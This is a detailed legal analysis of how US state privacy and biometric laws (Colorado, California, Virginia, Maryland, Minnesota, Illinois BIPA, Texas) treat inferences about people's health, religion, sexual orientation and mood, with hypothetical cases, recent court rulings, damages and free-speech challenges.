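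Suppose the retailer computes the scores every week but never sends a coupon. The result is probably the same, because the act restricts the inference itself, whether or not the company acts on it. Deleting the scores and keeping only the purchases would not undo the violation, because the act sets no minimum time that a company must hold the data. The retailer could argue that a score nobody looks at does not associate a customer with anything. That argument is more persuasive if its engineers only wanted to measure the model's overall accuracy and never attached a score to an account. In Nevada the retailer could also argue that it never used the scores, but it did use the purchases to infer who was pregnant.

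If the retailer stores only the purchases and never runs the model, it holds no consumer health data under Washington law, even though it could quickly compute the scores. It could also sell the purchase records to a data broker without the customers' signatures. A broker that does business in Washington would need the customers' consent to run its own pregnancy model on those records, but the customers would have no easy way to learn that the broker had them.

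## Consent, access, deletion and profiling rights over inferred traits

If a guess about someone counts as personal data, a comprehensive privacy law usually lets that person see, correct and delete it. If the guess is also sensitive data, most of these laws require the company to get consent before making it. Legislators wrote these rights mainly for records that people provide and can recognize, such as a mailing address. The rights work less well for guesses, because the person may not know that a guess exists and the company can easily make it again after deleting it.

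### Consent before the inference

Colorado has the most explicit consent rule. The legislature required consent for processing sensitive data, and the state's Department of Law specified in Rule 6.10 that this includes sensitive data inferences, such as a guess about a customer's health. As in Washington, accepting general terms of use does not count as consent, and neither does leaving a pre-ticked box ticked. The company must explain what data it will use and why, and name any company that will buy the sensitive data. People can withdraw consent at any time, and the company should then delete or anonymize the data within a reasonable period.

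The rules also cover loyalty programs like the one in Case B. The retailer may not require members to consent to a pregnancy score unless every benefit of the program depends on the score, and most discounts do not. A Denver customer who refuses therefore keeps the general discounts, though the retailer may withhold the baby coupons.

Colorado exempts some short-lived inferences about people over 13 from the consent requirement, but only if the company meets all of these conditions:

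1. The purpose would be obvious to a reasonable consumer from the context and their relationship with the company.
2. The company permanently deletes the inference within 24 hours of collecting it or of finishing the processing, whichever comes first.
3. The company does not transfer, sell or share the inference with any affiliate, third party or processor (a firm that handles data on its behalf).
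4. The company uses the inference and the data behind it only for the express purpose it disclosed.

The company must also describe these inferences in its privacy notice and document how it deletes them. In practice, the 24 hours start when the company makes an inference, because that happens before it finishes using the inference.

Suppose a visitor to a recipe site searches for Passover dishes. The site infers that she is Jewish, hides recipes that use leavened bread for the rest of her visit, and deletes the inference that night. This probably qualifies, but only if the site runs its own computers. A cloud provider that processes the inference for the site is a processor, so the third condition, read literally, rules out most services that rent their computing power.

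The chatbot in Case C does not qualify. It keeps its note for weeks, and someone asking for recipes would not find it obvious that the system was estimating his sexual orientation. If the company deleted the note nightly and had the chatbot infer his orientation again each morning, it might satisfy the 24-hour condition, but the purpose still would not be obvious.

### California's right to limit use

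California generally lets a business infer sensitive traits without asking the person, and restricts its use of those inferences only if the person objects. California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) regulations give the business 15 business days to comply with an objection and don't let it require identity verification first. The business must also pass the objection on to its service providers and wait at least 12 months before asking the person to reconsider.

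After a request to limit, a business may still use sensitive information to provide the service an average customer would expect and to "improve, upgrade, or enhance" its own service. The chatbot company might argue that remembering users' traits is an enhancement. The example in the regulations, a car rental company testing whether its software reads driver's licenses correctly, suggests a narrower exception. Any such use must also be reasonably necessary and proportionate.

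The right to limit covers only the traits on California's list of sensitive information, so a person cannot use it to restrict inferences about her income or mood.

### Access to the inference

Colorado's Rule 4.04 expressly includes "inferences, derivative data, marketing profiles" in the data that a company must provide on request. In California, Attorney General Bonta interpreted the statute in 2022 to require similar disclosure if the business uses the inference to build a profile. A California business has 45 days to answer a request and can extend this to 90 if it explains the delay.

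Colorado's rule also requires companies to avoid "incomprehensible internal codes" and to add explanations where an average consumer would need them to decide whether to correct or delete the data. This would help someone in "Group 47", the advertising segment described earlier, because the label alone is meaningless to him. If the platform built the group to find gay customers, the rule seems to require it to tell him so, but if a clustering program produced the group by accident, the platform may have no explanation.

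### The trade-secret defense

Companies object that disclosing inferences could reveal how they make them. In an opinion, California Attorney General Bonta agreed that the CCPA does not require businesses to disclose trade secrets, but he distinguished an algorithm from its results. The retailer in Case B would have to tell a customer her score but could keep its model secret. Commenters had often raised the objection, but Bonta wrote that none had given his office a concrete example of an inference that was a trade secret or would expose one.

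He did not rule out that an inference could be a trade secret. A business that withholds one must explain what it is withholding and why, and cannot simply call it "proprietary information." It must also prove that the inference is a trade secret, which is roughly something that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret.

If a model is simple, however, its results can reveal the algorithm. In the pregnancy model described in the first section, a customer who bought none of the listed products has a score of 2 percent. The formula s = ln(p / (1 − p)) converts this score into a total of about −3.9, which is the model's baseline. A customer who bought only lotion has a score of 7.6 percent, or a total of about −2.5, so the weight for lotion is the difference, 1.4. If the model used 300 products, 301 customers with suitably varied baskets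 could work out the whole model by pooling their exact scores. California's trade secret law does not treat reverse engineering as an improper means of learning a secret, so the retailer might have no claim against them.

This is a good argument for rounding the scores, but not for hiding them. A customer who learns that the retailer rates her "about 65 percent likely to be pregnant" has the information she needs, and rounding makes the weights much harder to calculate.

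Under Colorado's rules, a company may refuse to supply data in a portable format, such as a spreadsheet, if that would reveal a trade secret, but it must still show the person the data in another form. In the rules' example, a spreadsheet containing both the raw data and the inferences would expose the company's method, so the company may include only one of the two, as long as it makes clear that it holds both.

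### Correcting a wrong guess

California and Colorado both let a company refuse a correction if it decides that the disputed information is "more likely than not accurate". For many inferences, this will be hard to show. In the earlier base-rate example, few customers are pregnant and most of the retailer's "likely pregnant" labels are wrong, so any one label is probably false even before the customer offers evidence against it.

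The two states differ on when a company must accept a consumer's word. In Colorado, the consumer's assertion is enough if the company did not receive the data directly from the consumer and has no documentation to support it. A company never receives its own inferences from the consumer, so the outcome would depend on whether a model's score counts as documentation. That seems unlikely, since the score is what the consumer is disputing. California's similar provision applies only when the business "is not the source" of the information. A business is the source of its own inferences, so it must consider the consumer's word along with everything else but does not have to accept it.

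A company might also argue that its score is accurate because it was computed correctly, but this argument is weak when a retailer labels an account "likely pregnant" and acts on the label. Although a 65 percent probability is not false merely because the customer turns out not to be pregnant, accepting the argument would exempt every probabilistic guess from correction.

California also requires a business to ensure that corrected information "remains corrected". In the regulations' example, a company must prevent a data broker's next update from restoring the error. The retailer in Case B rescores every account weekly, so by the same reasoning it would have to stop its model from restoring the label. The chatbot company would have a similar problem, since assistants that consult their own notes tend to record old mistakes again.

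If a California business refuses to correct a person's health information, that person can have a statement of up to 250 words per disputed item added to their record. People have no equivalent right for inferences about their religion or sexual orientation.

The right to correct does nothing for someone whose secret the company has guessed correctly. He has to rely on deletion.

### Deletion

Bonta concluded that Californians can see the inferences a business makes about them because the right of access covers information collected *about* a person. By the same reasoning, they cannot require the business to delete those inferences, because the right to delete covers only information collected *from* them.

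She could reply that the guess came from data she supplied. This argument is persuasive when the company has only restated what she told it. If a user says she never eats meat and the chatbot notes "vegetarian", the company in effect collected that note from her. But the note "probably gay" in Case C adds something the user never said. The right to delete a guess weakens as the guess goes further beyond what the person disclosed, although the guesses that go furthest are often the most intrusive.

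A Californian can still require the retailer to delete the inputs, such as her purchase history. The retailer might then be unable to compute a new score, but it could keep the old one. If she disputes a wrong inference, the retailer can choose to delete it instead of correcting it, as long as this does not harm her.

Virginia's deletion right covers inferred traits because it applies to data "provided by or obtained about" the consumer. Colorado's applies to personal data concerning the consumer, which clearly includes inferences. But a Colorado company that got the data from a source other than the consumer may keep that data, provided it stops using the data for any purpose the law does not exempt. A company could argue that its own model is such a source. If that argument succeeded, the inference would stay in the company's records, where a hacker could still find it.

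### Data minimization

Data minimization rules limit what a company may collect or do with data even if nobody objects. Their effect on inferences depends on how the law sets the limit.

In Virginia and most other states, a company may collect what is reasonably necessary for the purposes it has disclosed. The company chooses those purposes, so a retailer that discloses "predicting your household's needs" has largely set its own limit. Colorado takes the same general approach but adds specific duties, such as reviewing at least once a year whether the company still needs personal data generated from photographs, video or audio. A Denver store that linked its mood estimates to loyalty accounts would have to justify keeping them each year.

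In California, a business needs consent to process data for a purpose that consumers would not reasonably expect and that is not compatible with the context in which the business collected the data. Under the regulations, consumers' reasonable expectations depend on their relationship with the business, the type of data, how the business obtained it, how clearly the business disclosed the purpose, and how visible the involvement of any other companies is.

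This requirement could matter more for inferences than the right to limit, because it applies before anyone complains and is not confined to sensitive traits. A shopper who joins a loyalty program expects the retailer to record her purchases and offer discounts. She probably does not expect it to estimate whether she is pregnant, unless it prominently told her it would. The retailer may therefore need her consent in California. It would correctly respond that shoppers know loyalty programs use purchases to choose offers, but that does not show they expect a guess about their health.

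Maryland has the strictest rule. Even with consent, a company may not collect, process or share sensitive data unless this is strictly necessary to provide or maintain a specific product or service that the consumer requested. If an inference counts as sensitive data there, the retailer could not compute the pregnancy score even for customers who agreed to it. A customer could still allow the inference by requesting a service that needs it, such as a program that predicts when she will want maternity products. The retailer would have to offer that as a real service, because a general wish to send better coupons is not something the customer requested.

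### Opting out of profiling

Colorado, Virginia and most other states with comprehensive laws let people opt out of profiling only when it contributes to decisions with "legal or similarly significant effects". *CCPA Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits* (Francis and Gluck, 2025) traces this limit to Article 22 of the GDPR, which the states adapted. These decisions typically concern lending, housing, insurance, education, criminal justice, employment, health care, or access to essential goods and services.

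None of the three test cases involves such a decision. The store's camera chooses a picture for a screen, the retailer sends coupons and the chatbot adjusts its suggestions. If a lender bought the pregnancy score and used it to turn down a loan, the customer could opt out, but she would have to know about the score first. Even then, a Colorado company may refuse her request if a human with authority to change the outcome gave the data meaningful consideration. The company would have to explain the logic of the profiling and the human's role in plain language.

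People can also opt out of the sale of their data and of targeted advertising. Opting out of sales would stop the retailer from selling a customer's score to a diaper company. The targeted advertising opt-out generally covers advertisements based on activity across other companies' sites and apps, so it would not stop coupons the retailer bases on its own sales.

### Minnesota's right to question a result

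Minnesota's comprehensive law, in force since July 31, 2025, goes beyond an opt-out. A person profiled for one of these significant decisions can question the result and learn the reason for it. Where feasible, the company must also explain what the person could have done to get a different decision and what they might do to get one in the future. The person can review the data used and, if the decision rested on inaccurate data, have the data corrected and the decision reevaluated.

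Suppose a landlord's screening software infers from an applicant's late-night shopping at discount stores that he is unemployed, and rejects him. The shopping records are accurate, so the landlord could say there is nothing to correct. The applicant would answer that the label "unemployed" is itself personal data, that it is false, and that the software used it in the decision. His argument is stronger if the software stored the label as a separate step. If the model went straight from the shopping records to a rejection, he could still learn the reason, but there might be no false statement for him to correct.

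### California's risk assessments and automated decisions

California regulations that took effect on January 1, 2026 require a business to assess the risks before it starts certain kinds of processing, including processing sensitive personal information. The chatbot company and the retailer would therefore probably each need an assessment. For processing that began before 2026 and continues, the assessment is due by December 31, 2027.

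Two kinds of inference require an assessment even if the business uses no sensitive information:

- inferring traits of a job applicant, student, employee or contractor from systematic observation, such as video recording or location tracking
- inferring traits of any consumer from her presence in a sensitive location, such as a clinic, pharmacy, food pantry, union office or place of worship

The traits covered include health, economic situation, interests, reliability and behavior, but not age, sex, religion or sexual orientation. A warehouse that used cameras to score its workers' reliability would need an assessment. A Los Angeles clothing store that guessed its shoppers' moods would not need one under either provision, because shoppers are not workers or students and the store is not a sensitive location. The store might need one if it used identifiable shoppers' faces to train emotion-recognition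 software, which is a separate ground for requiring an assessment.

The stated goal of an assessment is to restrict or prohibit processing whose privacy risks outweigh its benefits, but the business weighs them itself. By April 1, 2028, it must submit an attestation and a summary of the assessments it completed in 2026 and 2027, according to CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). The agency and the attorney general can demand the full reports, which the business must provide within 30 days.

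The rules on automated decisions apply from January 1, 2027. A business that uses technology to replace, or substantially replace, human judgment in a significant decision must tell people beforehand, let them opt out, and explain on request how the system produced its output and how the business used it. It does not have to disclose trade secrets. Significant decisions are those about lending and other financial services, housing, education, employment and health care. They do not include insurance, although Colorado's opt-out covers it. The regulations expressly exclude advertising.

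California's rules protect job applicants and employees, whom Colorado's law does not treat as consumers. They would cover an employer that let emotion-recognition software choose whom to hire. But the employer could avoid the rules by having a manager review the software's output along with other relevant information, provided the manager understands the output and has authority to reject it. Francis and Gluck note that earlier drafts also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, which would have included many such arrangements. Even without a manager, the employer need not offer an opt-out if it uses the software only to assess applicants' ability to do the job, and the software works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. It would still have to give notice and explain the result on request.

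### What the chatbot user can demand

The table shows how three states would require the company in Case C to respond to the user's requests about its note, leaving aside the general exemptions.

| Request | California | Colorado | Virginia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show me the note | Must comply | Must comply | Almost certainly must comply |
| Correct it, because it is false | Must consider the request, but his word may not be enough | Must comply unless it has documentation that the note is probably accurate | Must correct inaccurate data, though the statute gives little detail |
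| Delete it | Can argue that it did not collect the note "from" him | Must delete it, or perhaps only stop using it | Probably must comply |
| Make no such guess without my consent | Must comply if users would not reasonably expect the guess | Must comply | Must comply if a guess "reveals" orientation |
| Explain how the system made the guess | Can refuse | Can refuse | Can refuse |

In all three states, the company can refuse to explain its method because the chatbot made no significant decision about him. He can see the conclusion but may never learn which messages led to it. Virginia's right to a portable copy covers only data he provided, so the company could leave the note out of a downloadable file, but he could still ask to see it.

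In Colorado, his strongest complaint is that the company never asked for consent. He can make it without revealing his sexual orientation, because it does not depend on whether the note is true.

In California, he can ask for a correction if the guess is wrong, and the company might choose to delete the note rather than dispute his sexual orientation. If the guess is right, he has nothing to correct, and the company can argue that he has no right to delete the note. He could still ask the company to limit its use of the note and to delete the messages it was based on, or argue that the company needed his consent in the first place.

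## Who is exempt and who can enforce

The chatbot user in Case C can demand to see his note only if the law covers the company, and the demand helps him only if someone can enforce it. Every comprehensive privacy law exempts some organizations and some kinds of data. BIPA also has gaps, and the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, ruled on three of them in July and August 2026.

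### Gaps in the comprehensive laws

A state privacy law can exempt an entire organization or only certain data. Suppose a bank infers its customers' religion from their card payments. The federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act covers the information a financial company collects from its customers. Every state with a comprehensive law exempts either the companies subject to that act or the data it covers, so the inference probably falls outside state law. The type of exemption matters for people who are not customers. If the state exempts only the data, the bank still has duties toward someone who browses its website without opening an account, but it has no such duties if the state exempts the bank itself.

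The Centre for Information Policy Leadership compared these exemptions in November 2025, before the four laws of 2026.

| Exempt in most states | States without the exemption |
|---|---|
| Data about employees | California |
| Nonprofits | Colorado, Delaware, Minnesota, New Jersey, Oregon |
| Colleges and universities | California, Delaware, Maryland, New Jersey, Oregon |
| Student records under federal education law | New Jersey |

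Almost all of the laws also exempt government agencies.

The employee exemption leaves out some of the inferences that can hurt people most. An employer in Virginia could use software to guess which workers are pregnant or about to quit, and the state's privacy law would give those workers no right to see the guesses. A California employer large enough to be covered by that state's law would have to show workers the guesses on request.

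Size thresholds exempt many small firms. Nebraska, Minnesota and Texas instead exempt companies that count as small businesses under federal standards, which vary by industry and can include firms with hundreds of employees. The chatbot company in Case C might therefore have a million users and still be exempt in Texas if its revenue is low. Texas requires even small businesses to get consent before selling sensitive data, but that company does not sell data.

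Health privacy law creates a similar problem for the retailer in Case B if it also runs pharmacies. HIPAA covers the prescription records but not the lotion sales. If a state exempts only the data HIPAA covers, its privacy law still applies to the pregnancy score. If a state exempts any organization HIPAA covers, the retailer could argue that its pharmacies exempt the whole company. A court might reject that argument, particularly if separate companies run the pharmacies and the loyalty program.

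All the comprehensive laws also exempt data covered by the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, which regulates credit bureaus and tenant screening services. This weakens Minnesota's right to question the result of profiling. If a screening service's report to a landlord wrongly labels an applicant unemployed, the applicant may have to dispute the label under the federal act, because the state right may not cover it.

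### BIPA's exclusions

BIPA has no size threshold, and it covers employees. Many of its leading cases concern workers who clocked in with a fingerprint. But its definition of a biometric identifier excludes information captured from a patient in a health care setting, along with information collected, used or stored for "health care treatment, payment, or operations" under HIPAA.

The Illinois Supreme Court held in *Mosby v. Ingalls Memorial Hospital* (2023) that the second part of the exclusion can cover health workers' data as well as patients'. Nurses had sued over the fingerprint scans they needed to open medication cabinets.

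The Seventh Circuit was more skeptical in a case about eyeglasses. According to FindLaw's *Clements v. Gunnar Optiks, LLC*, Gunnar sells glasses that it claims relieve eye strain from screens. Its "virtual try on" feature scanned shoppers' faces through their cameras to show them how the frames would look. William Clements sued because the company had not obtained written consent. Quarles' *Seventh Circuit Narrows BIPA Healthcare Exemption* explains that an Illinois appeals court had already ruled in another suit that Gunnar's online shop was not a health care setting. In federal court, Gunnar therefore argued that it collected the scans for treatment. The trial judge agreed and dismissed the case.

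On July 10, 2026, the Seventh Circuit revived the case. Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that a judge should not accept this early in a case that the glasses work. Even if they do, he wrote, Gunnar used the scans to show how the glasses looked, a purpose that seemed "aesthetic, not medical". He also read the word "under" to imply that a company must comply with HIPAA to benefit from the exclusion. He left all these points open for evidence.

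His second reason matters most for inferred traits because it depends on the purpose of the scan, not the purpose of the product. The exclusion would cover an emergency room that scanned patients' faces to estimate their pain. It probably would not cover a cosmetics chain that scanned shoppers' faces to guess who had a skin condition and then advertised creams to them.

BIPA also exempts financial institutions subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. Norma Cisneros sued Nuance Communications, which supplies the brokerage Charles Schwab with software that checks callers' voices against stored voiceprints. Schwab is exempt as a financial institution, and on August 28 the Seventh Circuit held that Nuance is too. LAW.co's *Norma Cisneros v. Nuance Communications, Inc* (2026) reproduces Judge Easterbrook's reasoning. BIPA uses the federal definition of a financial institution, which includes firms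 whose business the Federal Reserve considers closely related to banking. A Federal Reserve regulation lists authenticating the identity of people conducting transactions as one such business.

Easterbrook exempted Nuance only "to the extent that" it authenticates Schwab's customers. If the software also estimated callers' age or stress, Schwab would still be exempt. Nuance could not rely on the same part of the regulation for that work, though another part might exempt it.

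BIPA exempts contractors for state agencies and local governments while they do that work, as National Law Review notes. It binds only private entities. If a city hired a company to estimate the moods of passengers at a bus station, neither the city nor the company would need the passengers' consent under BIPA. But a public contract doesn't exempt everything a company does. Union Pacific cited its contract with Chicago's commuter railroad when truckers sued over fingerprint scans, but a federal judge rejected that defense in August 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Union Pacific Stuck With Truckers’ Biometric Privacy Lawsuit* (2025). Bilyk (2026) reported in *State contractor exemption doesn’t shield UP from truckers’ IL fingerprint scan suit* that the suit, which may include thousands of drivers, could go ahead.

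### Scans that stay on the phone

A company may also fall outside BIPA if it never controls the scan. Samsung's phones come with a Gallery app that measures the faces in a user's pictures, turns the measurements into templates and groups the pictures that match. Users sued, alleging that they could not turn this off and that Samsung had never asked for their consent. The Seventh Circuit ruled for Samsung on August 7, 2026, in an opinion published by FindLaw.

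BIPA's duties apply to a company that is "in possession of" biometric data, or that collects, captures or otherwise obtains it. Judge John Lee held that all these terms require some degree of control over the data. He relied on *Cothron v. White Castle*, where the Illinois Supreme Court read the verbs in the consent rule that way, and on a state appeals court's similar reading of "possession".

The plaintiffs argued that Samsung did have control, because it decided what the app measured and how the phone stored the results. A federal court had accepted a similar argument about Apple in *Hazlitt*. Lee preferred a 2024 ruling on Microsoft's face scanning software that distinguished control of the software from control of the data it produces. He compared the phone to a camera lucida, a drawing aid that uses a prism to project a subject onto paper. An artist might use one to fill a portfolio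 with accurate portraits, but nobody would think the manufacturer possessed them.

The comparison is not exact, because an artist chooses whom to draw, while the Gallery app analyzes every face in every picture. Lee's answer was that nobody forced the users to photograph faces, but the friends and strangers in the pictures did not make that choice. BIPA's definition of a private entity includes individuals, so if the user collects the scans, a literal reading might require her to get a written release from everyone she photographs, which legislators probably did not want.

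Lee also noted that the plaintiffs had not alleged that the face data was stored anywhere except on their phones, or that Samsung could "access, modify, or use" it. The plaintiffs pointed out that users could back up their photos to Samsung's servers, but Lee saw no reason to assume that the templates went with them. He acknowledged that companies know far more about their software than customers do, but he required the customers to plead specific facts before they could demand Samsung's records.

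Lawyers from Mayer Brown, writing for the Washington Legal Foundation, advise companies to create and store biometric data only on the user's device and to give up any ability to access it. This is good for privacy when the data is used to sort a family's photographs, but less reassuring when it is used to learn something about the user.

Suppose a shopping app measures a user's face on her phone, estimates her mood and sends the company only the word "annoyed". The company never receives the scan, so it could argue that it does not control the scan. The label is not biometric information, because nobody uses it to identify her. BIPA might therefore cover neither the scan nor the label. Her best reply is that the company uses the face data, since its software derives her mood from the scan and reports it back. By contrast, the complaint against Samsung did not show that Samsung learned anything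 from the templates.

The ruling helps the store in Case A less, because the store runs the camera and the software itself and so is like the artist. The firm that sold it the software is like the camera lucida's manufacturer, unless the software sends scans or results back to that firm.

### Encrypted scans on Apple's servers

Seven weeks after the Samsung ruling, Judge Nancy Rosenstengel decided how far "control" extends when a company stores data it says it cannot read. The suit, which began as *Hazlitt*, was over Apple's Photos app. Photos represents each face it finds as 128 numbers, which the plaintiffs call a faceprint. Apple syncs this data through its own servers with end-to-end encryption, so only the user's devices hold the key.

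Rijo (2026), in *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos*, reports that Rosenstengel ruled on September 30 that Apple controls the synced data despite the encryption, because it can still lock, move or delete it. This is compatible with the Samsung ruling, where nobody had plausibly alleged that the templates left the phone. But Lee described control differently, in terms of access, modification and use, and Apple could argue that a company that only stores a locked file does none of these.

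Neither side disputed that Apple had published no retention policy for this data and had obtained no written consent. Rosenstengel still refused to rule for the plaintiffs, because factual questions remained about whether the faceprints are scans of face geometry, whether they can identify anyone, and whether Apple controls the copies that stay on users' devices. She ruled for Apple on one point, removing a group of users whose claims rested only on cropped pictures of faces.

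The ruling is more about the risks of storing a scan than the risk of inference. If Apple cannot decrypt the faceprints on its servers, it cannot estimate anyone's age or mood from them there.

### What a BIPA violation costs

Companies fear BIPA because it gives individuals a private right of action. Under Illinois's *740 ILCS 14/20*, a person can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or her actual damages if they are higher. A court can also order the company to pay her legal fees and change its practices. The fixed sums matter because few people could prove what an unauthorized face scan cost them.

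For several years the main dispute was whether "each violation" meant each scan. In *Cothron* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a new claim arises every time a company scans or transmits someone's biometric identifier. The plaintiff, an employee of the hamburger chain White Castle, had scanned her fingerprint to see her pay stubs and use the company's computers. White Castle estimated that damages for about 9,500 employees could exceed $17 billion. The court acknowledged the danger of "annihilative liability" but noted that damages are discretionary and left the problem to legislators.

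Legislators responded with an amendment in August 2024. Under it, a company that repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method commits a single violation, for which that person is entitled to "at most, one recovery". A similar rule applies to repeated disclosures to the same recipient.

On April 1, 2026, the Seventh Circuit held in *Clay v. Union Pacific* that the amendment applies to lawsuits already under way, a question its text had not addressed. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) summarizes the reasoning. In Illinois, a change to remedies generally applies to pending cases, while a change to what the law requires does not. Legislators had amended the section on damages, not the section on companies' duties. Judges also already had discretion over damages, so the amendment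 did not take a guaranteed sum from any plaintiff.

A worker who clocks in and out with a fingerprint on 250 days provides 500 scans. If her employer never got her written release, the maximum fixed damages she could recover for the collection are as follows.

| Employer's conduct | Each scan counts (*Cothron*) | One recovery per person (2024 amendment) |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent | 500 × $1,000 = $500,000 | $1,000 |
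| Intentional or reckless | 500 × $5,000 = $2,500,000 | $5,000 |

She might have a separate claim if the employer also sent her fingerprint data to a payroll company without consent, since the amendment limits claims for collection and disclosure separately. In *Clay*, one plaintiff alleged about 1,500 scans, worth up to $7.5 million under the old rule, according to Smith, Gambrell & Russell (2026). The firm adds that the ruling does not bind Illinois state courts, which could still decide the question differently. Plaintiffs with older claims therefore have a reason to prefer state court, and Cybersecurity Law Report's *BIPA Litigation Dynamics Following Seventh Circuit Clay Decision* lists choice of forum among the things the ruling is likely to affect.

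The amendment also reduces the damages for adding an inference to an existing violation. Suppose an employer has scanned faces at the door for a year without consent, then starts computing personality scores from each new scan. Before 2024, each scan was another violation. Now the new scans probably count as part of the employer's existing violation, so the scoring adds nothing to the fixed damages unless it helps show recklessness.

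Damages can still be very large when a company scans many people. Techlicious puts Apple's maximum exposure at $32.5 billion, or $5,000 for each of the 6.5 million Illinois iPhone users in the suit. If Apple were found only negligent, the maximum would be $6.5 billion. The September ruling may also have shrunk the group. If the store in Case A scanned 20,000 different shoppers and lost, it would face up to $20 million for negligence, more than many clothing stores are worth. Because the store kept no names, lawyers would struggle to find most of the shoppers entitled to the money.

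Private suits usually end in settlements, which do not always change what the company does. Clearview AI built a face recognition search engine from photographs it gathered online. The settlement of a class action against it gave the class a stake in the company but did not require it to change its practices. According to the Illinois State Bar Association's *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2026), the Seventh Circuit sent the settlement back in July 2026 because of flaws in the process, but found no substantive problem with the stake or with the lack of required changes.

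### State officials as the only enforcers

Outside Illinois, people usually cannot sue over a biometric scan or an inference. Washington's health data law is the main exception. California's comprehensive law lets people sue over certain data breaches, but not when a business refuses to disclose an inference or fails to limit its use.

State attorneys general have an important advantage over private plaintiffs because they can usually demand documents before filing suit, though they still need a reason to start looking. The Samsung plaintiffs lost partly because they could not describe how Samsung's software worked without seeing its records, and they could not see those records without a valid complaint. The power to demand documents matters more for inferences than for fingerprint clocks, because a worker knows that she has scanned her finger, but a customer rarely knows that a retailer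 has scored her.

### California's cases on health audiences

California's case against Healthline, a website with articles about medical conditions, is the closest the state has come to a penalty for an inferred trait. In July 2025 Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a $1.55 million settlement. He alleged that Healthline kept sharing readers' data with advertising companies after the readers had opted out. The data included the titles of articles they had read, and some titles, such as one addressed to people newly diagnosed with HIV, suggested that the reader had a particular disease.

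Healthline had not diagnosed anyone, but it shared article titles from which advertisers could infer a diagnosis. Bonta relied on California's rule about consumers' reasonable expectations, arguing that readers would not expect a health site to share such titles with advertisers. This theory avoids most of the difficulties with "revealing" a trait, because Bonta did not have to prove that anyone had made an inference or that it was correct. The settlement barred Healthline from sharing titles that suggest a diagnosis.

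The same theory could apply to the pregnancy score in Case B, but the claim would be harder to win. A title about a new HIV diagnosis nearly states the condition, whereas a lotion purchase suggests pregnancy only when a model combines it with other purchases. The retailer also does not share the score.

Data brokers openly sell such inferences. In January 2026 the California Privacy Protection Agency announced a $45,000 fine against Datamasters, a Texas company, for not registering as a data broker. Datamasters sold lists of people with Alzheimer's disease, drug addiction and other conditions, as well as lists sorted by age and apparent ethnicity. The agency had earlier used the same law against Background Alert, which sold guesses about people's relationships.

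Registration cases are easy to prove because the agency does not need to show where a label came from or whether it is accurate. But the fine for failing to register is $200 a day, regardless of how many people are on a broker's lists or how sensitive the information is. The agency also required Datamasters to stop selling Californians' personal information, which probably cost the company more than the fine did.

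### The Texas settlements

Texas has collected the largest sums. Its biometric statute lets the attorney general seek up to $25,000 for each violation, five times the highest fixed damages in Illinois. Attorney General Ken Paxton sued Meta in 2022 over Tag Suggestions, the Facebook feature at issue in *Zellmer*. Meta settled in July 2024 for $1.4 billion, which went to the state. Illinois users had earlier settled a private suit over the same feature for $650 million, which went to them and their lawyers.

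Google agreed in May 2025 to pay Texas $1.375 billion to settle several suits, so the total covers more than biometric violations. Paxton had accused Google of tracking people's locations after they turned off a location setting, misleading them about private browsing, and collecting voiceprints and face geometry through products such as Google Photos and its voice assistant.

Paxton's biometric claims concerned technology that matches a face or voice to a particular person, and his location and browsing claims concerned what Google had told its users, so neither case was about inferring traits. Meta and Google settled before any court decided how far the Texas statute reaches, so the attorney general could still try to use it against a store that scans shoppers' faces only to guess their moods.

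## Whether states may regulate inference: free speech and federal preemption

Instead of settling, as Meta and Google did in Texas, a company could challenge a state's statute by arguing that the First Amendment protects the company's inferences about people or that federal law preempts the statute.

### The free-speech argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Creating and sharing information is speech.
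2. An inference is information that a company creates.
3. A rule that requires consent for some inferences but not others restricts speech because of its content.
4. The state must therefore meet a demanding standard to keep the rule.

Colorado's consent rule illustrates the third step because it depends on the subject of the inference. A retailer there may infer that a customer likes jazz without asking her, but it needs her consent to infer that she is Catholic.

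The first step comes from the US Supreme Court case *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc* (2011). Pharmacies sell records of which doctor prescribed which drug, data firms turn the records into reports on each doctor's habits, and drug makers use the reports to plan sales visits. Vermont barred pharmacies from selling the records, or letting anyone use them for marketing, without the doctor's consent. It also barred drug makers from using them for marketing. The Court struck the law down six to three, and Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech". In a law review article titled *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, Bhagwat (2012) warned that hints in the opinion threatened a broad range of rules on disclosing personal information.

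### Whether a guess that nobody hears is speech

Kennedy's sentence settled less than it seems to. Vermont had asked the Court to treat the records as a commodity, as a federal appeals court had done when it upheld a similar New Hampshire law and compared such records to "beef jerky". Kennedy saw no need to decide, because Vermont's law singled out one kind of message and one kind of speaker and would have failed either way. The precedents he cited also concerned information that someone passed on, such as a beer label or a credit report.

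The retailer in Case B shows its pregnancy scores to nobody, but it could argue that the First Amendment sometimes protects creating information as well as sharing it. In *ACLU v. Alvarez* (2012), for example, the Seventh Circuit protected people who record police officers in public. But the court reasoned that the right to publish a recording would mean little without the right to make it, and the retailer does not plan to publish its scores. The chatbot company in Case C has a stronger claim, because its note that a user is probably gay affects what the chatbot tells him.

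States can't safely argue that forming a conclusion is never speech, because no state could require a newspaper to get a senator's consent before concluding from interviews that the senator was ill. The defense therefore has to be that the retailer, unlike the newspaper, computes scores in bulk, for private commercial use, about people of no public interest.

A precedent Kennedy cited supports that distinction. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a credit bureau had wrongly told five subscribers that a building firm was bankrupt. The credit report was speech, but the controlling opinion gave it less protection because it concerned a purely private matter. A pregnancy score is a similar product. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting in *Sorrell*, would have gone further and reviewed Vermont's law as ordinary business regulation.

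### Clearview's defense

Clearview AI, the face search company, made the free-speech argument against BIPA in two courts. It said it was only analyzing photographs already public on the internet, much as a search engine does. Law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer supported Clearview, while the digital rights group EFF filed briefs against it.

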